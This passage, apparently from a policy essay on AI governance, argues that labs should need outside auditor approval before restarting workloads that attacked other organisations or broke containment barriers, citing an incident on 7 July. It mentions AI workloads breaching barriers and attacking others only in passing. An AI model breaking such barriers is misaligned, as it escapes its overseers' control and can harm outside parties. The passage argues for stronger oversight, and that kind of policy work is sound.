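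Outside approval seems worth requiring only for restarting workloads that have attacked other organisations or broken the barriers meant to prevent such attacks. The second condition matters more, because a rule that required an outside victim would not have applied on 7 July. For now, the auditors whom the labs have promised to hire are the most realistic choice to give this approval, even though a company that pays its auditor can also replace it. A lab could strengthen the auditors' authority to refuse a restart by committing in its published framework not to overrule them, and by telling the regulator whenever it dismisses one.
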